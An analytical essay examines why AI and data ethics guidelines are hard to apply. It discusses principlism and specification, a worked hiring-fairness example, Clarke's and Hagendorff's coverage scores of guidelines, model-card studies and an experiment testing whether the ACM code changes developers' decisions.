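# Why AI and data ethics guidelines are hard to apply in practice

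## What ethics guidelines ask of the people who build AI and data systems

An ethics guideline for artificial intelligence (AI) or data is a document, usually without legal force, in which a government, company, professional body or research group publishes how people should develop and use such systems. Most guidelines consist largely of principles, which are general norms such as fairness, privacy or transparency. Practitioners have to act on these principles. They include anyone who designs, builds, evaluates or deploys an AI or data system, such as engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Practitioners cannot tell from a principle alone what to do in a given project. For example, a team that builds software to rank job applicants may agree that the software should be fair and still not know which applicants it should rank highest.

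Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, classify guidelines as "soft" governance, as opposed to the "hard" governance of legislation. A practitioner who ignores a guideline rarely faces any penalty. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and could name only two penalties, damage to reputation and, in some professional bodies, restrictions on membership. Hagendorff thinks this weak enforcement is part of why guidelines appeal to companies, which can point to their own principles when legislators consider binding law. Critics call this ethics washing. Even a team that wants to follow a guideline still has to work out what it requires.

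Some of these documents concern data ethics and others AI ethics. Data ethics deals mainly with how people collect, share and reuse data, including who consented, who may see the records and for what purpose. AI ethics deals mainly with what a system does once trained, such as how often it errs and whom its errors hurt. The two are not clearly separate. In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, Whittlestone treats algorithms, data and AI as one subject because they overlap and nobody can fully separate them, but Hagendorff left guidelines on big data, algorithms and robotics out of the comparison. For the team with the hiring software, the reuse of old personnel files is a data ethics question and the ranking is an AI ethics question, and the same few people have to answer both.

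### Where the guidelines came from

Computing had professional codes before it had AI guidelines. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, two of the field's largest professional associations, have published and revised codes of ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) finds these codes short and theoretical compared with medical codes, with few specific norms of behaviour.

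Medicine supplied the model for many of the newer documents. Physicians long saw their duty as doing what they judged medically best for the patient. Thomas Percival, whose 1803 book was the model for the American Medical Association's first code in 1847, thought a doctor should withhold a truth that might kill the patient. Scandals helped to change this view of duty. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the experiments of Nazi doctors. In the United States, a national commission produced the Belmont Report of 1978 after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* describes how the commission tied each of its principles to a procedure: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence (doing good) to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection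 of research subjects. In the same years, Beauchamp and James Childress developed four principles for medicine as a whole: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice. Ethicists call this approach principlism.

The surge of AI documents began around 2016, when the Obama administration published a report on the future of AI and the IEEE published a first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) trace the surge through the next two years in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. In 2017 several thousand researchers and others signed the Asilomar AI principles, and the ACM issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability. Google published its own list in June 2018. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had produced such statements, many of which overlapped. Some scholars proposed that most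 of the lists reduce to the four principles of medical ethics plus "explicability", meaning that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it. Whittlestone and colleagues could not tell whether this agreement was substantial or arose because the groups had read the same papers.

### From principle to specification to judgement

The philosopher Henry Richardson described the step between a principle and a decision in a 1990 paper, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. Specification means narrowing a general principle by adding who, what, when and how, until it directs action in a type of case. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, gives Richardson's three conditions:

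1. Everything that satisfies the narrower norm also satisfies the original one, if one reads both as if they allowed no exceptions.
2. The narrower norm adds substance, such as by whom, to whom or by what means someone is to act. Rearranging the logic of the original or carving out an exception does not count.
3. The added clauses are relevant to the original norm.

Beauchamp gives the example of a physician who also does research. The physician owes present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge, and these duties can conflict. One specification would forbid physicians to use their own patients as research subjects. But in some circumstances everyone may be better off if the same physician fills both roles. A better specification would then allow this only after the physician tells the patients about the dual role and any conflict of interest in it. The last step is the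 context-specific judgement, a decision about what the principle requires in one project, given its purpose, data, affected people and law. Here the physician has to decide whether a particular patient, who may be ill and frightened, has understood the disclosure.

A rule can seem to meet Richardson's first condition and still fail it. Beauchamp and Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) points out that a patient may change their mind while still competent and never amend the document. A doctor who then follows the directive obeys the rule but overrides the patient's most recent wishes.

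### A hiring example

Suppose an employer has 100 jobs to fill and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the employer knows which applicants would succeed in the job, 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. The employer could hire those 100 people or the 50 most promising applicants from each group.

| | Take everyone who would succeed | Take 50 from each group |
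|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, first group | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate, second group | 40% | 50% |
| Rejected although they would succeed | 0 | 10, all in the first group |
| Accepted although they would not succeed | 0 | 10, all in the second group |
| Chance of a place for a first-group applicant who would succeed | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of a place for a second-group applicant who would succeed | 100% | 100% |

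Both policies can be called fair. Under the first, everyone who would do the job well gets it, whatever their group. Under the second, the groups get equal shares of the jobs, which matters to anyone who thinks the difference between 60 and 40 results from worse schools or earlier discrimination.

No method of selection can avoid errors and also select both groups at the same rate. If the employer makes no errors, each group's selection rate equals its share of people who would succeed, so the rates differ. If the employer takes the same number *n* from each group, with *n* between 40 and 60, it rejects at least 60 − *n* good applicants in the first group and hires at least *n* − 40 people in the second who will fail at the job. The errors therefore total at least (60 − *n*) + (*n* − 40) = 20, and the minimum is larger when *n* is outside that range. The employer can choose who bears the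 errors but cannot bring the total below 20 while keeping the rates equal.

The principle that hiring software should treat applicants fairly is hard to specify. One possible rule is to select the same proportion of each group. An employer could follow it and still fill the second group's 50 places entirely from the 60 applicants who would fail, hiring none of the 40 who would succeed. The rule therefore needs a clause saying that the most promising applicants within each group come first. Another possible rule is to select those who would succeed, whatever their group. If success means a good rating from managers who favour the first group, software that follows this rule will reproduce their favouritism, so the rule needs a clause about how to measure success.

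With those repairs, each rule is a reasonable specification of fairness for someone who already understands fairness in the corresponding way. Richardson's conditions do not determine which rule to use. The example assumes that the team knows who would fail at the job. A real team has only predictions, so it has to ask how good they are for each group. It also has to ask whether the employer could train the ten people in the second group who would otherwise fail, and what the law allows (US employment law gives weight to differences in selection rates). These judgements depend on context, and a team filling a different job could defensibly make them differently.

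### Why the clauses never run out

Furlan collects several reasons to think that no guideline can have enough clauses to settle every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that rules in human language always have an open texture, so applying them takes interpretation and discretion. Any clause added to a rule contains new words that need interpreting too. When Richardson specified the norm against killing for the case of a severely malformed newborn, the result depended partly on whether the child would be "better off dead", which is hardly easier to settle than the original question.

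Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument applies to rules of every kind, including those of arithmetic. A person who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 can usually continue the series, but those four numbers fit any number of rules, and no finite list of examples contains the skill of knowing how to go on. The same consideration can also count against an act in one case and for it in another. Lying normally counts against an act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of liar's poker, where a player who refuses to lie spoils the game. Anyone writing a principle would have to foresee every combination of facts to list all such reversals in advance.

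Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this proves only the limits of human rule-writers, since a complete moral code could exist even if nobody could write it down. Furlan replies that the relevant combinations of facts may be infinite, in which case no finite code would capture them. People who write guidelines don't need to settle this dispute, because any document they produce will be finite and its readers will meet cases the writers did not think of.

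*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* favors weighing the competing considerations openly in each case over specification, because a finished rule hides the reasons behind it. Richardson thinks such weighing is arbitrary, but the worry about hidden reasons seems to apply to guidelines. A rule of equal proportions doesn't mention the ten good applicants it turns away or the ten unsuitable ones it lets in, and a team that inherited the rule for hiring air traffic controllers, for example, would badly need to know about the unsuitable ones.

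### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Doctors also work with open-ended principles, with some success. Mittelstadt attributes this success to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim, since doctor and patient both want the patient well, and fiduciary duties back it by legally requiring doctors to put the patient's interests first. A developer of hiring software has a duty to shareholders and a contract with an employer, but no such obligation to the applicants. Medicine also has a long professional history, with settled norms of good conduct that are revised after each failure, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect. It has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, accreditation and the discussion of hard cases. Designers have methods for building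 values into technology, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities. Finally, medicine holds its members accountable. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery can keep working.

Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that medicine faces financial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders, and answers that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests. This is a fair answer, but it gives regulators much of the credit that would otherwise go to the principles. Mittelstadt also grants that high-level principles rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions, which rest mostly on institutional policies and precedents. And professional traditions did not protect the patients in the Tuskegee study,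 even though American doctors had had a code of ethics since 1847.

The comparison also cannot show which of the four things matters most, because medicine has all of them and AI development, as Mittelstadt describes it, has none in comparable form. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, of research on unethical behaviour at work, offers a little evidence on this. It found no discernible effect from the mere existence of a code, and an effect only where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture. AI development is a broad category, and a team that builds a diagnostic tool for a hospital does have patients to think of and medical regulators to satisfy. Since Mittelstadt wrote, the European Union has also put legal duties on the developers of some systems through its AI Act of 2024.

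Not everyone agrees that principlism works even in medicine. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that nobody can specify or balance the four principles without a theory of what is good for human beings, which principlism lacks. Morley and colleagues are more encouraged by the medical precedent, which they see as evidence that people can apply abstract principles. They compare principles to a country's constitution, which nobody criticizes for being useless for regulating medical appliances. The comparison holds only if something like a legislature and courts can fill in the detail, which is close to what Mittelstadt says AI development lacks.

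### Starting from conflicts between principles

Whittlestone and colleagues propose starting with the tensions between principles. They define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals in which it seems necessary to give up one to realise the other. For example, a committee of the UK House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out a diagnostic program that outperforms doctors and could save lives but cannot give such an explanation, a trade-off the committee did not mention.

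They single out four tensions as central:

- using data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy;
- more accurate decisions and predictions, against fair and equal treatment;
- personalised services, against solidarity and citizenship;
- the convenience of automation, against self-actualisation and dignity.

Conflicts can also arise within one principle, as they do with fairness in the hiring example. The same tension occurs in many projects, so resolving it in one can inform the standards for others. This is the advantage of this approach over treating every case as new.

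How to resolve a tension depends on its kind. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, and someone has to choose. Others depend on present technology or social conditions, and research or social change might ease them. The hiring conflict is both, depending on the timescale. For this year's 200 applicants, the 20 errors follow from the arithmetic, so the trade-off is strict. Over ten years, better training could bring the 40 up towards the 60, which would reduce the conflict. For strict trade-offs, Whittlestone and colleagues want a political process with extensive public engagement, because cost-benefit calculations tend to hide value judgements in numbers. That is reasonable for a national standard, but a product team with a deadline can hardly organise such a process and would have to rely on the result of someone else's.

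### Four explanations of the difficulty

Researchers and philosophers differ on why practitioners find guidelines hard to apply, and their explanations lead to different remedies.

Some people think ethics guidelines are hard to apply because the texts are too vague or incomplete, and they want better documents. A guideline may have poor coverage, meaning that it mentions only a small share of the relevant ethical requirements, or poor clarity, meaning that readers interpret its requirements differently. Whittlestone and colleagues complain that almost anyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase carries hardly any commitment. They contrast it with pledges not to develop autonomous weapons. These pledges are specific enough for others to hold a company to them, though they apply to only one sector and have many opponents.

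Another explanation is that practitioners lack the knowledge to apply guidelines, or the practical wisdom to see what matters in a situation and act on it. Beauchamp argues that using principles skilfully depends on character, moral insight and a sense of responsibility, none of which is itself a principle. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed practitioners and received 54 responses, too few for anything beyond descriptive analysis. Of the respondents, 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. When asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, and only 7% named autonomy and solidarity. The researchers took this to suggest that many practitioners see ethics as little more than compliance with data protection law. On this account, practitioners need more education and experience.

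A third group blames the organisations, because practitioners may understand a principle well but lack the time or authority to act on it. In the same survey, fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think it through. Interviewees said that without support from senior management, a sense of personal responsibility mainly exposes people to retaliation and burnout. Mittelstadt wants an ethics of AI businesses and objects to treating failures as the misdeeds of individuals. Those who share this view would change who has power over a product and what the company rewards.

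The remaining explanation is that principles take shape through practice, so it is misleading to speak of a "gap" between the two. Writing about bioethics in *Rules, practices and principles*, Hardman and Hutchinson argue that principles get their sense and power from practices. Beauchamp, though a defender of principles, comes close to this view when he writes that they are "not so much applied as they are explicated", through policies and decisions that people develop over time. John Rawls described moral reasoning as work "from both ends", in which a judgement about a case may lead someone to revise the principle, as well as the reverse. On this view, a hiring team that argues over the 60 and the 40 is helping to settle what fairness in hiring means, and someone who wants to understand a guideline should look first at what practitioners do with it.

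## Thirty guidelines scored against fifty principles

Practitioners may struggle with guidelines because the texts are incomplete. Roger Clarke (2020), in *Do Ethical Guidelines have a Role to Play*, looked for what 30 documents leave out and concluded that almost all of them fall far short of what people need for protection against AI. Clarke is a consultant in Canberra who spent many years on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, and the paper takes the side of the people whom systems affect. Its scores measure how much of a list of requirements each document covers, so they depend heavily on what the list includes.

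### How Clarke built the list

The list comes from an earlier article, Clarke's *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (2019). Clarke began with themes from previous reading, then searched academic, professional and policy literature for existing sets of principles. Clarke chose 30 that seemed significant for their sponsor, substance or reasoning. Governmental bodies published nine of them, companies and industry associations seven, non-governmental organisations six and academics four. The other four came from professional associations and associations with mixed membership. All were in English. Eight dealt with ethics in technology generally, including a 1998 article by Gary Marx on surveillance, and 22 dealt with AI, robotics or algorithms.

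Clarke then extracted each detailed proposition from each document and assigned it to a theme, changing the themes when a proposition did not fit. The later documents fitted easily, which Clarke took as a sign that more sources would add little. This produced 50 principles, each phrased as an instruction, under 10 themes. Clarke left out "human dignity" and "justice" as too vague to use without more detail. Many of the 50 are therefore narrower than a principle such as fairness and go some way towards specification.

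Clarke gave each document one point for every principle it showed some trace of, even if the mention was partial or weakly worded. Clarke (2019) applied the same method line by line to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles appeared just too late to be among the 30. The table counts the points by theme.

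| Theme | Principles | One of them, in short | Points for the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess impacts | 9 | Consider less harmful ways to reach the same objective | 2 |
| Complement humans | 2 | Design the system as an aid to people | 1 |
| Ensure human control | 7 | Have a human review decisions before anyone acts on them | 3 |
| Ensure safety and wellbeing | 6 | Avoid manipulating vulnerable people | 3 |
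| Respect values and rights | 6 | Treat people fairly and avoid bias | 3 |
| Deliver transparency | 3 | Explain decisions to the people they affect | 3 |
| Embed quality assurance | 9 | Test whether results are valid | 2 |
| Be robust and resilient | 4 | Recover promptly from incidents | 2 |
| Ensure accountability | 2 | Provide complaints, appeals and redress | 1 |
| Accept enforcement | 2 | Comply with the outcomes of external complaints | 0 |
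| Total | 50 | | 20 |

### The scores

The 30 documents covered 10.4 of the 50 principles on average. Clarke divided the publishers into 19 that were likely to favour formal regulation (governments, non-governmental organisations and academics) and 11 that were likely to favour self-regulation (companies and associations). The first group's documents averaged 12.8 and the second group's 6.4. Microsoft's document scored 5, IBM's and Google's 7 each, and Sony's 11. The OECD's scored 20. The highest score, 37, went to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

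Even basic requirements were often missing. Only 11 of the 30 documents called for an impact assessment, and 14 for effective remedies when something goes wrong. Clarke also reports that the average principle appeared in just over six documents, but this follows from the first result. Thirty documents averaging 10.4 points have 312 points in total, or about 6.2 for each of the 50 principles.

The four companies published their guidelines in 2018 and 2019, when they could have consulted many earlier ones, and Clarke infers that they "actively chose to fail". Clarke thinks guidelines written in the hope of self-regulation have no value to the public, and wants regulators and industry to share the work of making and enforcing rules.

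### Testing the yardstick

The 50 principles come from the same documents that Clarke scored against them. Suppose three guidelines contain ten principles each. If all three contain the same ten, the combined list has ten entries and every guideline scores 100%. If they have nothing in common, the combined list has 30 entries and every guideline scores 33%, although each still contains ten principles. The average can therefore be low because publishers chose different subjects as well as because they said too little.

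Adding a source can only lengthen the list of principles, which lowers the percentages of documents that lack the new material. Clarke's sources included a 1966 human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Two of the 50 principles closely match its articles, one on freedom of movement and one on freedoms such as expression, assembly and association. Clarke gave the OECD text a point under compliance with human rights law because it calls for respect for human rights. The text got no points under the two principles on particular freedoms, although human rights law protects those freedoms. The OECD could have gained two points by naming them, without requiring anything more of anyone.

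The list also has gaps of its own. It contains nothing on the environment and nothing on protecting whistleblowers.

Each principle is worth one point, including fair treatment, so a guideline for hiring software could omit discrimination altogether and still score 49 out of 50. Data security is worth two points because it appears under both quality assurance and robustness, and the OECD earned both with the same two passages. Weighting each theme equally, regardless of how many principles it contains, would barely change the OECD's score, raising it from 40% to 44%.

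The documents scored low even though the scoring was generous. For example, one principle requires a human to review decisions before anyone acts on them. The OECD got the point for mentioning safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", but Clarke points out that this phrase requires only that a review be possible. Clarke names five of the OECD's 20 points as doubtful in this way. Without them, its score would fall from 40% to 30%.

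The scores are less exact than they look. Neither of the two papers mentions a second scorer, and Clarke gives different scores for the same document in different passages. Marx's article gets 46% in one and 20 points out of 50 (40%) in another, and the Commission's 2018 draft gets 58% in one and 28 points (56%) in the other. These discrepancies are too small to overturn the contrast between the two groups of publishers. The make-up of the first group matters more, because it includes both the Commission's final guidelines and the draft of the same text. Without these two, the group's other 17 documents average about 10.5, and the gap between the groups shrinks by more than a third but is still large.

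A low score alone does not show bad intentions. A company may keep its rules on data security or complaints in other policies, and some of the 50 principles are already law in some countries, as Clarke acknowledges. Google's 7 points show that its published list is narrow, but they are weak evidence of what Google does or why it left things out.

A guideline with all 50 principles might also be harder to use than one with ten. Ten principles form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Most pairs never conflict, but some do. One of Clarke's principles calls for records that let someone reconstruct how a system reached a decision, and another for collecting as little personal data as possible. A hiring team that keeps every applicant's file so that an auditor can rerun the ranking follows the first at the expense of the second. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict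 challenges* (Petersen, 2021) discusses how decision-makers should handle such conflicts, using the example of software that helps judges pass sentence. Clarke accepts that any of the principles may conflict with others and leaves the balancing to the reader. The longer list would help a team that had forgotten about appeals, but not one trying to choose between the two hiring policies in the earlier example.

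### Other lists, other rankings

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents containing non-legal norms, excluding academic and legal sources, for signs of worldwide agreement. They found that publishers were converging on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) but differed considerably on what these mean and how to carry them out. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents and identified at least 17 recurring principles.

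Clarke complains that Jobin and colleagues missed more than a dozen of the 50 principles, including all nine on assessing and justifying impacts, both on complementing humans and five on human control. The lists differ partly because Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents by value, whereas many of Clarke's principles are procedures, and an impact assessment can serve almost any value. Still, the complaint matters for practitioners, because a team can schedule an impact assessment but not non-maleficence. Clarke's list also omits two of Jobin and colleagues' categories, sustainability and dignity. Clarke rejected dignity as vague.

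Hagendorff paid particular attention to what the guidelines omit. The version published in 2020 compares 22 guidelines on 22 issues. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they contain only brief mentions. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 guidelines. Only three dealt with protecting whistleblowers, and only two with the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. Hagendorff observes that the most popular issues are those for which engineers have technical fixes or are working on them. Engineers can write software to measure a difference in selection rates, for example, but not to decide what a company owes the people who label its data.

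Hagendorff concedes that some omissions result from the choice of documents. Robotics, for example, looks neglected because the sample leaves out guidelines on robots. Other omissions reflect the date. Hagendorff excused the guidelines for ignoring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, because it was "purely speculative", but few people would leave it off a list of issues for that reason in 2026.

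The average guideline covered 10 of Hagendorff's 22 issues, or 45%. That is more than double the 21% that Clarke found, even though Hagendorff's rule for awarding a point was stricter. Some publishers appear in both studies, so comparing their scores can show how far the result depends on the list of issues.

| Publisher and document | Clarke, of 50 | Hagendorff, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2018 version | 28 (56%) | 9 (41%) |
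| OECD principles, 2019 | 20 (40%) | 12 (55%) |
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | 11 (22%) | 12 (55%) |
| Google's AI principles | 7 (14%) | 6 (27%) |
| Microsoft's AI principles | 5 (10%) | 6 (27%) |

The Commission's text comes first on one list and, on the other, falls behind the OECD's and the Asilomar principles and below the average. It has much to offer on safeguards, which fill Clarke's list, while Hagendorff's includes policy subjects such as research funding and the future of employment. Anyone who wants to call a guideline "comprehensive" therefore has to name the list. (The OECD updated its principles in May 2024, so both of its scores belong to the older text.)

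The two studies do agree that companies' guidelines cover fewer issues. The gap looks much smaller in Hagendorff than in Clarke, with an average of 9.1 issues for guidelines from industry and 10.8 for those from science, but two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* raise the industry average. They cover 14 and 18 issues, and the later version has more than 100,000 words. The other six industry guidelines average 6.8.

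AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, keeps an inventory of guidelines. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of the inventory's more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Haas and Gießler do not define a practical mechanism, so the figure is rough. Clarke's scores cannot show whether enforcement is practical, because a document earns points for mentioning complaints and sanctions, whether or not anyone exists to hear the complaints. Haas and Gießler add that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the IEEE's guidelines, although many of their engineers belonged to the IEEE. They wonder whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none, but offer no evidence that they do.

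Where these studies agree, it is partly because they drew on the same documents. Hagendorff used AlgorithmWatch's inventory to check for missing documents, and later researchers reused the collection that Jobin and colleagues assembled. Most of the documents came from Europe and North America.

### The same word for different demands

A guideline with good coverage can still be unclear. Microsoft's principles covered six of Hagendorff's issues in 75 words, or about a dozen words per issue. Google's covered the same number in 882 words, but the two score the same if only issues are counted.

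In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), Ryan and Stahl tried to work out what the principles in these guidelines require. They took 82 guidelines from Jobin and colleagues' collection, added nine, and kept the same 11 broad principles. Under each principle, they listed the narrower issues covered in the guidelines and the instructions for each issue. They divided transparency into eight issues, including explainability, interpretability and disclosure.

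Three organisations' guidelines all support transparency, but following them would mean very different work for a team building hiring software. IBM wanted organisations to be open about why they use AI and what benefits and harms may follow, which the team could do with a page on the employer's website. An American software industry association wanted them to document how a system makes certain decisions and to be able to reproduce those decisions for an audit, so the team would have to keep records and old versions of the software. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, wanted high-stakes fields such as health care and criminal justice to reconsider whether to use "black-box" systems, whose workings people cannot inspect. If the team thought hiring was one of those fields, it might have to abandon its product.

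Justice and fairness are divided into 16 issues, including equality, equity, consistency and inclusion. Defenders of a hiring policy that takes everyone who would succeed could find support among these issues, and so could defenders of a policy that takes equal numbers from each group.

Ryan and Stahl rewrote the guidance as statements of what AI organisations should do, but these often don't specify when or how. For example, one instruction is to explain a system's technical functioning and decisions "whenever possible", which leaves the team to decide when that is. Ryan and Stahl also chose not to check whether the instructions are justified or consistent with one another. Their compilation is a better starting point than the word "transparency", but a reader who tried to follow all of it might find that some instructions rule out others.

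Some of the difficulty comes from how the guidelines are worded. Clarke found that few of the 30 documents distinguish between the researchers who invent a technique, the companies that sell it and the organisations that use it, and those few do so in only one principle. Clarke also criticises the ACM's 2017 statement for asking people only to "be aware of" problems, and the IEEE's document for passive sentences that leave unclear whether an engineer or an employer has to act. A team that buys a ranking model from one company and sells hiring software to another could easily conclude that such a sentence applies to someone else.

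Clarke, Hagendorff, and Ryan and Stahl all judged the documents by reading them. A direct test of clarity would give several practitioners the same guideline and compare what they took it to require. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, used an easier method, an opinion survey of 99 AI practitioners and "lawmakers" (a label that includes lawyers) in 20 countries. Respondents rated 15 possible obstacles to ethical AI that the researchers had taken from earlier literature, and 41 practitioners and 20 lawmakers agreed that vague principles were an obstacle.

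The table with these counts lists 52 practitioners and 29 lawmakers, or 81 people in total, but the sample was 99. Using the table's group sizes, 79% of practitioners and 69% of lawmakers called principles vague. If the 18 missing people were all practitioners, the practitioners' share falls to 59%, below the lawmakers', so the survey can't establish which group was more likely to call principles vague. The best overall figure is 61 out of 99, or 62%, because the researchers divide by 99 when they give percentages for other obstacles.

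The survey also doesn't show that vagueness is the main problem. About 80 respondents agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle, while between 56 and 69 agreed with each of the other 14 obstacles. Vague principles tied for eleventh. When people agree with nearly every item on a list, their answers give little information about which item matters most. Practitioners in interviews also describe the guidance as too abstract, so the complaint is real, but this survey supports blaming practitioners' lack of knowledge at least as much as blaming the guidelines' wording.

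### From guidelines to model cards

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares what guidelines require with what developers write down. A model card is a short document that developers publish alongside an AI model, describing its uses, performance and limits. The researchers drew 43 ethical requirements for model cards from 26 guidelines, three templates for documenting AI, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They recorded which requirements each source covered.

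The European Commission's 2020 assessment list for trustworthy AI covered 34 of the 43 requirements, and the original model card template, from researchers at Google, covered 20. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 between them, and five for models popular in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, covered 11. A requirement counted toward a group's total if any card in the group met it. The cards mostly described what a model could do and how well. None explained how the model reached its outputs or described a trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, though guidelines often discuss such trade-offs. A hiring company that downloaded one of these models would not learn whether its developers had noticed such a conflict or how they had resolved it.

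The drop from 34 to 11 exaggerates the distance between guidelines and practice. Of the 26 "guidelines", 25 are research publications, including the studies by Jobin and colleagues, by Hagendorff, and by Ryan and Stahl. A review of 84 guidelines raises more requirements than any one of them would. The Commission's list did well partly because the researchers added it for its breadth and some of the requirements came only from it. All ten cards also linked to further documentation, which may have contained some of what was missing, and a developer can test a model for bias without reporting it on the card. The omission of trade-offs is harder to explain, because prospective users would look for them on the card.

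Guideline writers also leave gaps in their own documentation. Knight, in *Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development* (2025), reviewed how authors develop ethics guidelines, focusing on AI and education. Knight counted a document as a guideline only if it discussed how to apply its principles. Among 182 items from four earlier reviews of AI ethics documents, only 14 sets of guidelines met this definition. Many of the others were policy recommendations, plans for adopting AI or lists of principles with little elaboration. By this standard, much of what researchers have counted as AI ethics guidance does little to help practitioners apply principles.

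Other searches brought Knight's total to 47 sets of guidelines, some of which concerned research ethics in general. Forty-one of the 47 suggested approaches to ethical problems, and 28 gave cases or detailed applications. These shares are high partly because Knight had already excluded bare lists of principles. Thirty-three sets described some basis for their content as a whole, but only ten did so for the approaches they recommended. Knight did all the searching and coding alone. The searches ended in May 2023, so the counts exclude the guidelines that followed the spread of chatbots.

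In a smaller group of openly licensed guidelines, Knight noticed that those on AI mostly treat ethics as a matter of getting the most benefit from the technology, which can push aside the option of not using it. The OECD's guideline fits this pattern, since Clarke gave it no points on whether it requires organisations to justify their objectives or to consider less harmful ways of achieving them. A hiring team that followed such a guideline closely could spend months improving its ranking software without asking whether the employer needed it.

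Knight found that authors who explained how they had developed their guidelines had most often consulted stakeholders (19 sets) or experts (16). Consultation can reveal whether people find a text sensible and whether it omits something they care about, but not whether reading it changes their decisions. Authors reported empirically testing their approaches for only one of the 47 sets.

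## An experiment with the ACM code of ethics

The ACM intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions, so people who have read it should decide at least some cases differently from people who have not. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and found no significant difference. The experiment could not have shown that ethics codes do not work, though some later writers interpreted it that way.

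### Eleven decisions at an imaginary company

The students came from a third-year undergraduate course and earned extra credit for taking part. A survey company recruited the professionals, who worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience.

The researchers first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but found that people might not remember such decisions or feel comfortable discussing them. Instead, they sorted 82 posts from a question-and-answer website for programmers into six topics, such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. They wrote 15 short scenarios based on these posts and adapted six more from an earlier study of business students. After a trial with nine graduate students, they kept 11 of the 21. Because people don't need a code of ethics to answer easy questions, they favored scenarios on which the students had disagreed.

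Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the backbone was the ACM code, and they also saw a short version of the code and a link to the full text. Everyone then read the 11 vignettes in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

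One vignette resembles a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took code home and soon left to work for Uber. Waymo sued, and the companies settled for $245 million. In the vignette, the developer can download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The ACM code requires members to honour confidentiality, which counts against taking the data home, but most people avoided that option even without reading the code. Only 7 of the 90 people in the control group took the data home, compared with 5 of the 78 who saw the code.

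In another vignette, a developer has to decide whether to write software that evades a test. The case resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars reduced their pollution to legal levels only when their software detected an inspection.

| Would choose to | Saw the code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Take the data home (students) | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
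| Take the data home (professionals) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Write the test-evading software (students) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write the test-evading software (professionals) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

For each vignette, the researchers compared the two groups' answers with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which does not assume that answers follow a bell curve, and corrected for running 11 tests. They found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. They logged the students' visits to the web page containing the code, and excluding the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent 30 seconds on the page did not change the results. They did not track the professionals for privacy reasons, so it is unknown how carefully the professionals read the code.

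### What the null result leaves open

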